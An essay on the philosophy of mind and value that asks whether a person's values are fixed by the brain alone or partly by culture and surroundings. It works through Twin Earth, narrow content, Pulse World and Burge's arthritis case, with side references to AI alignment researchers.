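# Are Human Values in the Brain, or Partly in Culture and Environment?

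## What it means for values to be in the brain

A person's values are what that person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge outcomes and conduct. Preferences only rank one option above another, so a commuter can prefer the early train without valuing trains. Philosophers disagree about what determines a person's values. Internalists hold that the state of the person's brain fully determines them, so an exact copy of the brain would have the same values anywhere. Externalists hold that they also depend partly on the person's surroundings, including other people, a common language, institutions, records and the natural world. On this view, two people with identical brains could value different things. The dispute comes from the philosophy of mind, where it covers thoughts of every kind. Versions of it also appear in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and among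 researchers who want machines to act on human values.

In 2022, Linda Linsefors, then working on how to make AI systems do what people want, posted an essay on an internet forum titled *How I think about alignment*. Linsefors wrote, "Somewhere in my brain there is some sort of physical encoding of my values," but made no claim about how the brain encodes them. The encoding might be spread over the whole brain or be implicit somehow, as long as the information was there. A commenter objected that many people, especially decision theorists, assume without any basis the commenter could see that a person's values are independent of the world outside the brain. The commenter agreed that a brain acts as a pointer to what its owner values, but thought that at least part of the content, and perhaps a lot of it, may be elsewhere, "most likely in civilization's culture."

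Here, the content of a value means the outcomes or ways of acting that it favours over others. A pointer is an inner state that picks out some content without containing it, as a call number picks out a library book.

For a while the two misunderstood each other. Linsefors took the complaint to be that, on the essay's view, a brain could care only about its own states, and replied that this was obviously wrong, though some people do believe it. The commenter meant that a goal could be in the brain without being about brains. Where someone would have to look to identify a goal is unrelated to what the goal is about.

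### One value, five questions

Those two questions are easy to confuse, and three others are closely related. Suppose Maya looks after her eighty-four-year-old father for his sake and would think less of herself if she stopped. We can ask what this value is about, what caused it, what determines its content, what stores it, and where an outsider could read it.

Maya's value is about her father's meals, his balance on the stairs, and his long afternoons. Internalists accept that all of these are outside her skull.

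The causes of Maya's care for her father are mostly in the past. She grew up watching her mother nurse a grandmother, her parish praised that kind of care, and her genes presumably gave her some tenderness toward kin. Linsefors considered whether one could work out a person's values from causes like these without examining the brain, and doubted it. Too much of a life depends on chance, and some of the events that mattered have left no trace except in the brain they altered. People also don't simply come to value whatever the forces that shaped them rewarded. Maya's parish may have rewarded devotion that others could see, but she may have ended up caring about her father and not at all about who was watching.

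Internalists and externalists disagree about what determines a value's content. Suppose Maya thinks a daughter should see that her father is properly looked after. This value might favour moving him into her spare room or paying for a good care home. For internalists, which one it favours depends only on Maya's own dispositions, meaning what she would feel and choose if she thought it through. Externalists think it may also depend on what the people around her count as proper care, if she is trying to meet their standard.

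The word "in" can mislead here. Donald Davidson pointed out that a red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*. An identical patch with another cause would not be sunburn, even though sunburn is located only on the skin. Similarly, facts about Maya's town could help make her value the value it is while the value itself stays in her head. An externalist about content need not believe that parts of Maya's mind are outside her head.

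Some philosophers do believe something close to that, but their claim is about where thoughts are stored. They argue that the vehicles of thought, the physical things that carry a content, sometimes include objects outside the body, a view usually called the extended mind. Maya keeps a diary of her father's medicines, and one can argue about whether the diary is part of her memory without addressing who or what settles the meaning of "properly". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalism about vehicles and externalism about content are logically independent, and it is not unusual for a philosopher to accept one and deny the other. *How is Content Externalism Characterized by Vehicle Externalists* (Jutronić 2024) collects dismissive labels that extended-mind theorists have given to externalism about content, including "passive", "reactionary" and "merely causal". The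 last is unfair if it means that the surroundings only help to cause a thought, since content externalists claim much more than that.

An outsider can learn what Maya cares about from her calendar, her bank statements or the route of her evening walk, and one day might learn it from a brain scan. Evidence about a value can be anywhere, so finding some in her calendar does not show that the calendar helps determine what she values. The 2022 commenter framed the challenge as a question about where the data for learning a goal is located. Framed that way, it threatens internalism only if a perfect reader who had the whole brain and nothing else would still miss part of the answer. Showing that brains are hard to read is not enough, because the missing information could still be in the brain.

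The word "values" is also ambiguous. *a case for ai alignment being difficult*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes motives that evolution built in from what people learn to endorse through their culture. Maya has both. Her stomach lurches when her father stumbles, and she is convinced that children owe their parents care. She got the words for that conviction from other people, so an externalist has a much stronger case about the conviction than about the lurch. Someone could reasonably be an internalist about the lurch and an externalist about the conviction.

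### Holding the brain fixed

Philosophers say that a set of properties A supervenes on a set B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical state of the canvas. Authenticity and auction price do not, because they can differ between the original and the copy.

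Let B be the state of a person's brain, E the person's surroundings, past as well as present, and V(B,E) the values that a person with that brain has in those surroundings. Internalism is then the claim that

V(B,E) = V(B,E′)

for every brain state B and any two surroundings E and E′. Put the same brain in a different world and the values stay put; E drops out, and one may as well write V(B). Externalism is the denial of this. For at least one brain state and one pair of surroundings, V(B,E) ≠ V(B,E′).

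Externalists have less to prove than internalists. They need only one case in which values differ without a difference in brains, and it need only be possible, because the definition concerns what can differ. They can also accept that values depend mostly on the brain. Internalists have to rule out every such case, but they don't have to say that a value always takes the same form in the brain. Maya and her brother may share a value even if their brains are wired quite differently, since the formula forbids only a difference in values without a difference in brains. Internalists also don't have to say that anyone could work out a person's values by examining their brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even where one thing supervenes on another as a matter of logic, reasoning alone may not be able to uncover the connection.

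Supervenience is also only a pattern in which two things vary together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes an old worry that this pattern may be just a sign that one thing determines another, not the determining itself. So even if internalism is true, we still need an explanation of why it is true.

It is hard to say what belongs in B. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists, but argues that philosophers have no single thesis to agree or disagree about, because nobody can draw the boundary of the thinker in a way that suits the whole debate. One of Gertler's cases comes from Katalin Farkas. Two people in 1750 are alike except that one has meningitis and the other has a disease with the same outward signs and the same name, but a different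 bacterium. If the bacterium affects what they think when they think "meningitis is dangerous", the case should support externalism, since the argument parallels the standard externalist ones. But the bacterium is inside the skull, so if the thinker's boundary is the skin, or even the skull, the case doesn't threaten internalism.

For the question about values, the simplest remedy is to stipulate that B is the nervous tissue, including its cells, connections and activity, and that a bacterium living among the cells belongs to E. Gertler would object that this definition makes Descartes an externalist, though he is the usual model of an internalist. Descartes thought that no physical state, and so no brain state, fixes the contents of the mind. That misclassification seems acceptable when the question is explicitly about brains.

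The commenter was wrong, though, to find no basis at all for internalism, because Linsefors's essay contains the start of an argument for it. Linsefors pictures a chain of causes that runs from wanting an apple to eating one, and the chain starts in the body. The philosopher Stephen Stich made the general point in 1983 that explanations of behaviour should appeal only to what is happening here and now within us. If Maya's brain is enough to get her out of bed at three in the morning, her neighbours' standards seem to add nothing to the explanation. The standard reply is that people explain swellings by mosquito bites, and a mark on the arm is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito caused it. Internalists can answer that the condition of the tissue is enough to produce the swelling, whatever caused that condition. They are probably right about the tissue. But that shows only that Maya's brain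 is enough to produce what she does, and the dispute is over whether there is more to what she values than what she does.

### Why "culture shaped my values" settles nothing

People often say that their culture shaped their values, which is compatible with internalism. Let G be a person's genes and H the history of everything that has acted on the person since conception. Together these produce the brain, so B = F(G,H). The internalist adds that the brain determines the values, so the values are V(F(G,H)). A different culture would change H and therefore the brain, and the values might change as a result. This fits internalism because the values don't change while the brain stays the same. If Maya had grown up in a place where nobody expects daughters to do this work, she might feel no duty to do it, but she would also have a different brain.

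Externalists have to claim a tighter connection. They hold that contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on things in the external world, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* puts it, which means that those things are part of what makes a content what it is. Past events can be part of this too, so E has to include them. For example, if two patches of skin are identically red but only one was burned by the sun last week, only that one is sunburn. An externalist could likewise say that two identical brains differ in the content of their values because the two people were brought up differently.

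### Outside one brain, or outside all of them

"Civilization's culture" could be in two quite different places. It could be in the heads of other people, or it could be in things that are not heads: books, statutes, buildings, recordings. To keep these apart, split the surroundings E into O, the brains of everyone else, and R, the rest of the world. An individual internalist thinks that neither O nor R makes any difference once Maya's own brain is given. There is also a collective form of internalism, on which O can matter and R cannot:

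V(B,O,R) = V(B,O,R′)

A collective internalist could accept that Maya's neighbours help determine what she values, but would insist that everyone's brains together determine it fully, so no book can make a further difference.

The definition of culture can prejudge whether values are in the brain or partly outside it. In 1871 Edward Tylor defined culture as a "complex whole" that includes belief, art and law, and later anthropologists complained that this lumped together what is in the mind and what is outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture and Cognitive Science* (2011) sorts later definitions by which of these two parts they kept. Melville Herskovits defined culture as the man-made part of the environment, and Clifford Geertz defined it as a pattern of meanings embodied in symbols. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd define it as information that people acquire from others,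 by teaching, imitation and the like, and that can affect their behavior. Dan Sperber includes both mental and public representations, if they last and spread widely in a group. Definitions that start from external things tend to imply that culture is more than individuals' mental states, and psychological definitions may imply the opposite. A neutral definition has to leave the location open by defining culture as socially transmitted information and practices, whether they are held in people's brains, records or institutions.

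Researchers who study cultural evolution have debated where culture is stored. Turchin's *What's Cultural Genotype?* reports on a workshop that looked for a cultural counterpart to the genotype, the inherited information behind an organism's visible traits. Boyd argued that it is the information in human brains, since people had culture before they had books or memory chips, when brains were the only place to store it. David Sloan Wilson and Yasha Hartberg proposed that a sacred text can also be a cultural genotype, because people copy it accurately and it strongly affects their behaviour. Turchin found both views reasonable but wondered whether one concept could cover both neural circuits and ink on parchment. He eventually abandoned the concept, arguing that people learn by watching what others do and that the same behaviour is probably encoded in many different ways in different people's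 brains.

Boyd's argument shows that culture can exist without artifacts, but not that all culture is still stored in heads now that there are libraries. In the comments under the post, Turchin himself mentions the rutters in which early modern seafarers stored much of what they knew. But Wilson and Hartberg's proposal is about storage, so it doesn't establish externalism about values either. A commandment can sit in a book for centuries without fixing anyone's values if nobody's values refer to it. For the book to help fix someone's values, that person has to value, say, caring for a father as the book requires, and mean by that whatever the book in fact contains, including the pages that no living person remembers. Then a difference between two editions on a forgotten page could change V even with every brain held fixed.

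Philosophers of social science have a similar dispute about social facts in general. Ontological individualists hold that facts about individuals determine all the social facts. Epstein, in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, observes that almost everyone accepts this and argues that it is false. In a passage that appears in Understanding Society's *Supervenience and the social* (2015), Epstein argues that physical facts often help to determine social ones, and that many of these physical facts are not properties of persons on any plausible reading. For example, who owns a house might depend on an entry in a register that everybody has forgotten. This is compatible with physicalism, the view that the physical facts determine everything, because the physical facts that matter need not all be facts about people. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) offers two replies to this challenge.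 Even if Epstein is right, ownership is not a value, so collective internalists about values can accept the conclusion about houses and still maintain their view about Maya's values.

### What would count as evidence

Most of the evidence people cite on this subject compares two people, or one person at two times. The conclusions we can draw from such a comparison depend on which factors it holds fixed.

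| What differs | What a difference in values would show |
|---|---|
| Brain and surroundings | Nothing either way, since both sides expect it |
| Brain only | The brain contributes, which externalists already grant |
| Surroundings only | Externalism is true |

The last row is the one that matters, and it is the hardest to arrange. Surroundings change a person's brain as soon as the person notices them, so a study of two societies will nearly always belong in the first row. Philosophers avoid this problem by imagining duplicates. A rougher method is to look at real changes that a person has not yet heard about. If Maya's parish revises its book on the care of the old while she is asleep, her surroundings have changed but, as far as that news goes, her brain has not.

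Even then, the value itself has to differ. If Maya's father dies in the night, her wish to see him comfortable is the same wish, though it can no longer come true. If the pharmacy closes, she will need another way to get what she wants for him, but she still wants it. An internalist will try to show that in every supposed case, the surroundings change only whether a value can be fulfilled or how to fulfil it. Internalists also have a subtler defence, which Jerry Fodor worked out for beliefs. On this view, the brain fixes a rule that takes surroundings as input and gives a content as output. Maya valued "whatever the book asks" before the revision and still values it afterwards, and only the output has changed. The main remaining question is then whether such a rule is itself a value or only points to one.

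Maya's reaction when she finally reads the new edition gives some help in deciding between the two views. If she concludes that she was mistaken about what she was trying to do for her father, then the book had an authority over her values that her own opinion lacked, which is evidence for the externalist. If she shrugs and goes on as before, or adopts the new rule as a new idea she happens to like, then the book was at most a cause. Internalists could also point to values that survive a sudden change of surroundings, or to someone who recovered a value from a brain without consulting anything else, though no number of such successes would prove a claim about every case.

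## Identical brains in different surroundings

Hilary Putnam devised the most famous story about duplicates in different surroundings. He meant it to make a point about the meanings of words, and others soon applied it to beliefs and desires.

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) describes a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like ours, down to inhabitants who speak English. The liquid in its lakes is a compound with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and it quenches thirst just as well. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same thing there, but after some chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

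Putnam then considers 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, and Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth, are identical in appearance, feelings and interior monologue, and they hold all the same beliefs about what they call water. But Oscar's word referred to H2O in 1750 just as it did in 1950, because chemists discovered what water was without changing what the word referred to. By the same reasoning, Twin Oscar's word referred to XYZ all along. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", since two people can be in the same psychological state while their words refer to different things.

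The easiest step to doubt is the claim that the words already differed in meaning in 1750. Putnam defends it by describing how people introduce a word like "water". Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything else is water too if it is the same liquid. Finding out whether something is the same liquid may take any amount of research. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ water would therefore have been mistaken, even though nobody at the time could have corrected the mistake.

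Some people feel that XYZ would be a second kind of water, as heavy water is. Cohen (2008) answers that heavy water was discovered in the Earth's own water, which contains about one part in 6,500 of it and no XYZ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, if some of the Earth's lakes had turned out to hold XYZ, the word "water" would have covered both liquids and the twins would have meant the same thing by it.

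The set-up is also flawed because human bodies, including brains, are mostly water, so Twin Oscar cannot really be Oscar's duplicate. Putnam avoids this problem in another version, where only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, and the two metals have swapped names and abundance on Twin Earth. Oscar and Twin Oscar can then be identical down to the last molecule and still mean different metals by "aluminium". Most philosophers keep using the water example and ignore the flaw, since they could use the pans instead.

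### From words to wants

When the twins are thirsty, each thinks "I want a glass of water". If Putnam is right about the word "water", Oscar wants H2O and Twin Oscar wants XYZ, although neither has heard of either formula. Similarly, someone can want to thank the writer of an anonymous letter without knowing that the writer lives next door.

So the twins want different things even though their brains are the same. But their values may still be the same, because thirsty people want water for the relief it brings, and XYZ would bring Oscar the same relief. If relief is all he cares about for its own sake, the twins share that value and get relief from different substances.

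The argument is stronger when someone cares about a particular thing and would not accept a substitute. Suppose Maya has a twin with a matching brain and a matching father, and each woman cares about her own father. If someone swapped the two men overnight, each woman would contentedly go on cooking for the man and helping him on the stairs, but would be appalled to learn of the swap. She would want her own father back even if the other man were just as comfortable. Putnam similarly observes that nobody can be jealous of a person who doesn't exist, so jealousy, as we ordinarily speak of it, involves more than the jealous person. He calls such states psychological states in the wide sense, as opposed to narrow states, which presuppose nobody but the subject. Devotion to one's father is also a wide state.

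Internalists can answer in two ways. The bolder answer is that the twins' thoughts have entirely the same content. Gabriel Segal, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points to concepts such as ghost and phlogiston, which people meant to apply to a real kind of thing but which apply to nothing. A man who wants a ghost out of his house will act on that desire, and the desire explains what he does, though there is no ghost in his surroundings to give it its content. People reason and act in the same way whether or not the thing they have in mind exists. Perhaps, then, Oscar's desire for water doesn't get its content from the lakes either. This argument is persuasive about explaining action, but it doesn't address Maya's case, because her father does exist and she wants him, not a replacement.

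The other, more popular answer is that the twins want different things, but their desires also have a second content that both twins share.

### A rule that both twins carry

This shared, narrow content is the rule from Fodor's defence of internalism, a function from surroundings to ordinary, wide contents. Stephen White proposed much the same thing. Call the function N. For the thirsty twins,

N(Earth) = that I drink H2O

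N(Twin Earth) = that I drink XYZ

Both brains have the same N, but their planets supply different inputs. The word "here" works in a similar way. Everyone uses it according to the same rule, but the place it refers to depends on where the speaker is.

The input has to include the past. If a spaceship carried Oscar to Twin Earth tonight, he would still want H2O tomorrow and would mistake the XYZ in the tap for it. If he stayed for years, his "water" thoughts would presumably come to be about XYZ, and he would never notice the change. An externalist about values has to accept that a person might similarly come to want something different without noticing.

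Wide contents can also be written as functions that take a possible world and return whether the desire is satisfied there. Suppose the twins each want the glass in front of them to contain water, and consider three worlds.

| Whose desire | H2O in the lakes and the glass | XYZ in the lakes and the glass | H2O in the lakes, gin in the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar's, formed among H2O | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |
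| Twin Oscar's, formed among XYZ | not satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied |
| What the twins share | satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied |

The first two rows differ, which is Putnam's point. Each entry in the last row shows whether a world satisfies the desire that the person would have if they had grown up there. In symbols, the entry for a world w is N(w)(w), where w determines first what the desire is for and then whether it is satisfied. Philosophers call this row a diagonal proposition because its entries lie along the diagonal of a full table with one row for each world of origin. It captures what Oscar could tell someone in 1750. He doesn't know which liquid he grew up with, but he knows that he wants the glass to hold that liquid and not gin.

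David Chalmers has developed the best-known theory of this kind, a form of two-dimensional semantics. It uses two ways of thinking about a possible world. We can suppose that the world is actual. If our lakes turn out to be full of XYZ, then water is XYZ, and a wish for water is a wish for XYZ. We can also treat the world as a way things might have gone but did not. Given that our lakes hold H2O, they would not have held water if they had held XYZ. Chalmers defines narrow content by the first kind of supposition. The twins would answer every question of that kind in the same way, so they share narrow content.

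### Does the difference ever change a choice?

Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, reports that every undergraduate who hears about the twins thinks that if someone swapped their liquids, each twin would drink the wrong one without complaining.

The undergraduates are right. If each twin is offered the same two glasses, with H2O on the left and XYZ on the right, their matching brains receive matching signals and send matching commands to the hand. So if Oscar takes the left glass, Twin Oscar does too, and only one of them gets what he wanted. The only way to make them choose differently is to tell each man truthfully which glass holds the liquid from home. Oscar would hear "the left one" and Twin Oscar "the right one", and after hearing different messages their brains would no longer match.

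A difference in wide content cannot by itself change a choice. Fodor used this fact to argue for narrow content. He reasoned that we explain what people do by the contents of their desires, and that what a thing can cause depends only on what it is like inside. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth, because a fair comparison puts both in the same place. In the same place the twins would do the same things, so the contents that explain their behaviour must be contents they share. Tyler Burge replied that scientists often do classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ that pumps waste are different organs, even if a surgeon could swap one for the other and both would work.

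Burge's reply shows that wide descriptions are legitimate, but not that anyone needs one to predict which glass a twin will take. We need them to work out what each twin is asking for. A friend who knows the chemistry and wants to give Oscar what he is asking for should hand him the left glass, and should hand Twin Oscar the right one. Mixing up the glasses would be a trivial mistake, but mixing up the twins' fathers would not. Whether the difference between the twins matters therefore depends on whether we want to know what people will do or what would count as doing right by them. We usually ask about someone's values at least as much for the second reason as for the first.

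### Can anyone define narrow content?

Fodor admitted that nobody can state a narrow content, because any English sentence used to state it has wide content. Describing water as "the clear, drinkable liquid around here" doesn't avoid the problem, since one can invent a Twin Earth for "liquid" as well. By 1995 Fodor had stopped believing that narrow content was important for psychology.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker found a problem with the diagonal method. To fill in the table, we have to find Oscar's thought in other worlds, so we need to know what makes a thought there the same as his. The same physical pattern isn't enough, since in some possible creature that pattern might mean that dogs have fur. If the thought must have the same wide content, Twin Oscar doesn't have it. If it must have the same narrow content, we have to know the narrow content before we start. Chalmers avoids the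 problem by not requiring the thought to exist in the worlds under consideration. But he must then describe those worlds in a vocabulary for which nobody could build a Twin Earth, and several critics doubt that such a vocabulary exists.

In their 2018 book *Narrow Content*, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne accept that people can define narrow contents but deny that any of them is useful. They say a thought's content and the circumstances in which it occurs should at least determine whether the thought is true. Take two duplicates in identical offices who each think "I am in room 250". Only one is right, so the circumstances have to include who is thinking. (The same addition handles the two Mayas, who each care about "my father".) Their next example is Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical and who thinks "Kit is human" twice at once, once in each half. One thought is about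 a man called Kit on one side of him, and the other is about a wax copy of Kit on the other side. The two thoughts have the same inner character, thinker and time, but one is true and the other false. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne give more cases to answer anyone who adds further circumstances. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, summarize the book's thesis as saying that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless".

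Jackson and Stoljar (2021), in *Reflections on Mirror Man*, distinguish five ways of reading the case and argue that it doesn't refute internalism on any of them. Jerzak doubts that Mirror Man is one person rather than two joined together, and that we can point to a single thought in half a brain and ask what it means. He also notes that an internalist would have to give up very little, because the two thoughts differ only in being on the left or the right. A theory that allows that one difference to matter is still very far from saying that lakes and neighbours help determine what our thoughts are. Chalmers suggests allowing a content to depend on which particular thought it belongs to. Exact duplicates might then differ in content, but whatever fixed the content would still be inside the thinker. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Speaks*, acknowledge that many philosophers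 regard Chalmers's programme as the best hope for narrow content.

Mirror Man is not much of a threat to internalism about values. Internalism as a claim about V(B,E) concerns what a whole person values, so it needn't assign a content to each half of a brain. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne concede that Mirror Man would pose no problem for one way of assigning narrow contents to whole people, though they expect other problems. The problem Block and Stalnaker found is more serious, because an internalist who can say only that the twins share whatever twins share has not explained much.

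### The thermostat and the electrode

June Ku and a commenter applied these ideas to desires in an online exchange. Ku, who hopes to define a goal for AI from facts about human brains, posted *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* in April 2021. In the comments, Ku took the functionalist view that a physical state is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role. The commenter asked what the right role could be, since people's desires are mostly about the world, not their own brain states.

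The commenter's example was a simple thermostat, in which a metal spring bends with the temperature and so opens or closes a switch. If the switch closes when the room is cold and is wired to a heater, the device keeps the room near a set temperature. If it is wired to an air conditioner instead, the device makes a cold room colder. We couldn't learn which of these the thermostat tends to do by examining only the spring. Nor could we tell whether two thermostats were working together or against each other without following the wires.

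The commenter then imagined a newly built superintelligence that first meets a wireheaded human, someone whose pleasure centres are directly stimulated by a device. It might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it had first met humans in the environment where they evolved, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. The commenter said that the brains are basically the same and only what they are hooked up to has changed.

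The electrode is the weaker example. A brain under constant stimulation is in a different state from a brain looking for berries, so the comparison changes the brain as well as the environment and can't show whether values depend partly on the environment. The example also relies on what an observer would infer from a misleading first specimen, but an observer could misread a value even if it were entirely in the brain.

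One possible way to choose the right surroundings for a brain is to ask which ones suit it best. Daniel Dennett proposed a similar method in 1982 for identifying what a creature believes. But a baby that jerks its hand back from a hot stove is well suited to a world where heat does damage, even though it may not believe that heat does damage. Likewise, what a creature's reflexes are good for can differ from what it values.

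The thermostat is harder to dismiss because its inside really does stay fixed. Ku replied that the simplest systems with beliefs or desires refer only to their own sensory states, and that whether a system refers to anything further out depends on how it reasons. If a brain keeps track of causes and effects, and we can explain its workings better by thoughts about "whatever causes these sensations" than by thoughts about the sensations themselves, then its beliefs and desires refer to the outside world. A spring doesn't keep track of causes and effects in this way. Ku added that there is more to meaning than reference. In an example from Putnam, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals but still differ in meaning. They have different intensions, where an intension is roughly a function that gives the things a term refers to in each possible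 world. Ku argued that brains can fix intensions on their own, so we can use intensions to explain behaviour without any influence at a distance.

This is a good answer to the thermostat example. The spring has no goal of its own that the wires could settle, whereas Oscar has a rule by which he could work out, given enough information, which liquid he was after. But the answer is about what explains behaviour, and Ku's own scheme uses wide content elsewhere. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that before comparing people's utility functions, which score outcomes by how much each person prefers them, Ku translates them into the things in the world that they refer to. This matches the commenter's point about the two thermostats, because it means we have to look at what people's desires are connected to in the world to find out whether they want compatible things.

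The commenter replied by asking who the better explanation is better for. An intelligence that could track every particle in a brain would predict the person's movements without mentioning beliefs or desires. It would need a standard for when to describe a person as wanting something, and the commenter would want it to use the person's own standard. The demand is fair, but it does not favour externalism. If the standard is really the person's own, an internalist will say it is in the person's brain with everything else.

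### Pulse World

The Twin Earth thought experiment leaves much of the mind dependent only on what is in the head. Oscar and Twin Oscar want different liquids, but they want them equally badly, and if one is generous, so is the other. In *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, Fisher (2007) tries to show that even these similarities do not depend only on what is in the head.

Fisher's Pulse World orbits a pulsar, a spinning star whose beam sweeps over the planet a hundred times a second. The radiation would scramble a human brain and leave the person raving. The natives, called Pulselings, have brains much like ours in very different bodies. They build highways and study philosophy, but they evolved to depend on the pulses and would rave without them. Paula, a Pulseling, is driving along a highway, giddy and surprised that her exit has come up so soon. Edna, a human on Earth, is playing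 the saxophone to an audience and is afraid of squeaking. At one moment between two pulses, their brains happen to be exactly alike.

To show that this is possible, Fisher starts with one hypothetical neuron that fires only when both of its inputs are active. A pulse that adds a little stimulation could make it fire when only one input is active, so the same cell would follow a different rule. A sufficiently intricate pulse could change every cell's rule in a different way, and the brain that controls a saxophonist's body would control a tentacled driver's instead. Fisher claims only that such pulses are conceivable, not that the laws of physics allow them. Putnam's XYZ likewise only needed to be conceivable.

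If Fisher is right, the same brain state is fear in Edna and excitement in Paula, so their surroundings help determine which type of attitude each has, not just what it is about. Fisher lists moral character among the things that differ but doesn't describe either woman's. Suppose that, at the moment their brains are identical, Edna is a kind person who would stop playing if a child in the front row fell ill, and Paula is a callous one who would drive past a wreck.

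An internalist may say that the pulses interfere with Paula's mind, so she has no real thoughts. Fisher answers that human brains also stop working properly without oxygen-rich blood, or under too much gravity. And if physicists discovered that our sun sends out pulses that human thinking had always depended on, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever had a thought.

Fisher also argues that the past matters more than the present. If surgeons moved both brains, between two pulses, into identical vats in identical rooms, the brains would match and so would their surroundings. Yet it is hard to believe that the move alone would turn Edna's nervousness into excitement or the reverse. The brains would still differ in where they came from. Oscar's trip to Twin Earth suggested the same about his desire for water.

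### Is an instant long enough?

Bartlett replied in *Internalism and the snapshot conception of phenomenal experience* (2014) that Fisher assumes people have experiences at an instant, and perhaps they do not. A man who is dizzy for two seconds need not have an experience at each instant of that time, just as each moment of a tsunami is not itself a tsunami. In that case neither Edna nor Paula feels anything at the moment in question, so an internalist has no difference between them to explain. If people do have experiences at an instant, the two might share one without either noticing, as two films could share a single frame.

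Bartlett also considers a longer match between the two brains. Edna's and Paula's bodies and senses would soon make their brains differ, so we would have to cut off most of the signals between brain and world, say by having both of them meditate. But then it is no longer obvious that one could be happy while the other was not. If two brains matched for an hour, nearly everyone would expect the same feelings in both.

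Bartlett defends internalism only about experience, and accepts that Edna and Paula differ mentally at that instant in many other ways. These differences probably include their values. Maya values her father's comfort at every instant of a dreamless night, much as sugar is soluble even while it sits dry in the bowl. So we can't say that a value needs a couple of seconds to happen, as a spell of dizziness does.

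*Something Mental Is Just in the Head* makes an objection that does apply to values, which is that Fisher has misdescribed internalism. Many internalists think that a brain state's connections with the brain's other states, including earlier and later ones, make it the mental state it is. To refute them, Fisher would need two brains that match over time. The paper then imagines such a pair, Edna and "Super Paula". The physics of Super Paula's world translates between a brain full of saxophone pictures and a road full of traffic, so her brain matches Edna's for life. The paper concludes that Super Paula experiences saxophones while her body drives, cut off from her world like a brain in a vat. Fisher has replied that her states detect roads and so are about roads, which the paper dismisses as behaviourism. The dispute ends there, with each side relying on its own intuition about a very strange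 creature. But the objection to the original case doesn't depend on Super Paula.

Whether it is fair to test internalism with brains that are identical only for a moment depends on the kind of internalism. Some people think values are stored in the brain, so that a frozen brain or a perfect scan would still contain them. Linsefors's phrase about a physical encoding of values suggests this picture. The test is fair to this view, because stored values would be present at any instant, and Pulse World is a serious problem for it. Edna and Paula have the same stored structure, which yields kindness or callousness depending on what the surroundings do to it. The internalist could say, as with the two liquids, that the women share a rule, one that gives kindness without pulses and callousness with them. But that rule is not anyone's character, because it is equally compatible with kindness and callousness,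 whereas the rule that Oscar and Twin Oscar share is at least recognisable as wanting a drink.

Other internalists think that values depend on how a brain works over the time it takes to weigh a choice and make it. The pulses on Pulse World are ten milliseconds apart, which is too short a time to decide anything. Over any period long enough for a decision, Edna's and Paula's brains differ, so a difference in their values is no evidence against internalism. This is the better version of the view, and B should cover a period of time. But lengthening B doesn't answer Putnam, because the twins' brains can match for a lifetime even if different liquids fill their lakes, or different but indistinguishable men are asleep in the next room.

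## Wanting what a community's words mean

H2O and XYZ are different liquids whatever anyone calls them. To show that values are partly in culture, an externalist needs an example of two people with matching brains whose surroundings differ only in what other people say and do. The American philosopher Tyler Burge described such a pair in *Individualism and the mental* (1979).

### A patient who misuses a word

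Burge's argument has three steps. It starts with a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that he now has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

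Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. From birth until he tells the doctor his fear, the man goes through the same physical events. He picks up the word "arthritis" in the same way, feels the same pains and says the same words to himself. But here doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints, including whatever is wrong with his thigh.

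In the last step, Burge says that the man in the second community has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His word doesn't mean arthritis, none of his other words does, and it is hard to see where he could have got the idea. So the first man has a false belief about arthritis, and the second has a true belief about something else. Their bodies and histories match, so the difference must come from how the people around them use the word. It doesn't depend on how each man reacts to the doctor, because the example would still work if each died as soon as he voiced his fear.

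The arthritis case goes further than swapping one object for another. In *Other Bodies*, Burge describes Alfred, who believes that the apple in front of him is wholesome. If a rotten apple that looked identical had been there instead, Alfred's belief would be false, but Burge grants that he would be thinking the same thing about a different apple. One could say the same of Maya and her twin, who have the same devotion to different fathers. But the two patients don't share the idea of arthritis. Burge also applies this kind of argument to hopes, so it should work for wants.

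### A fair judge and a careful builder

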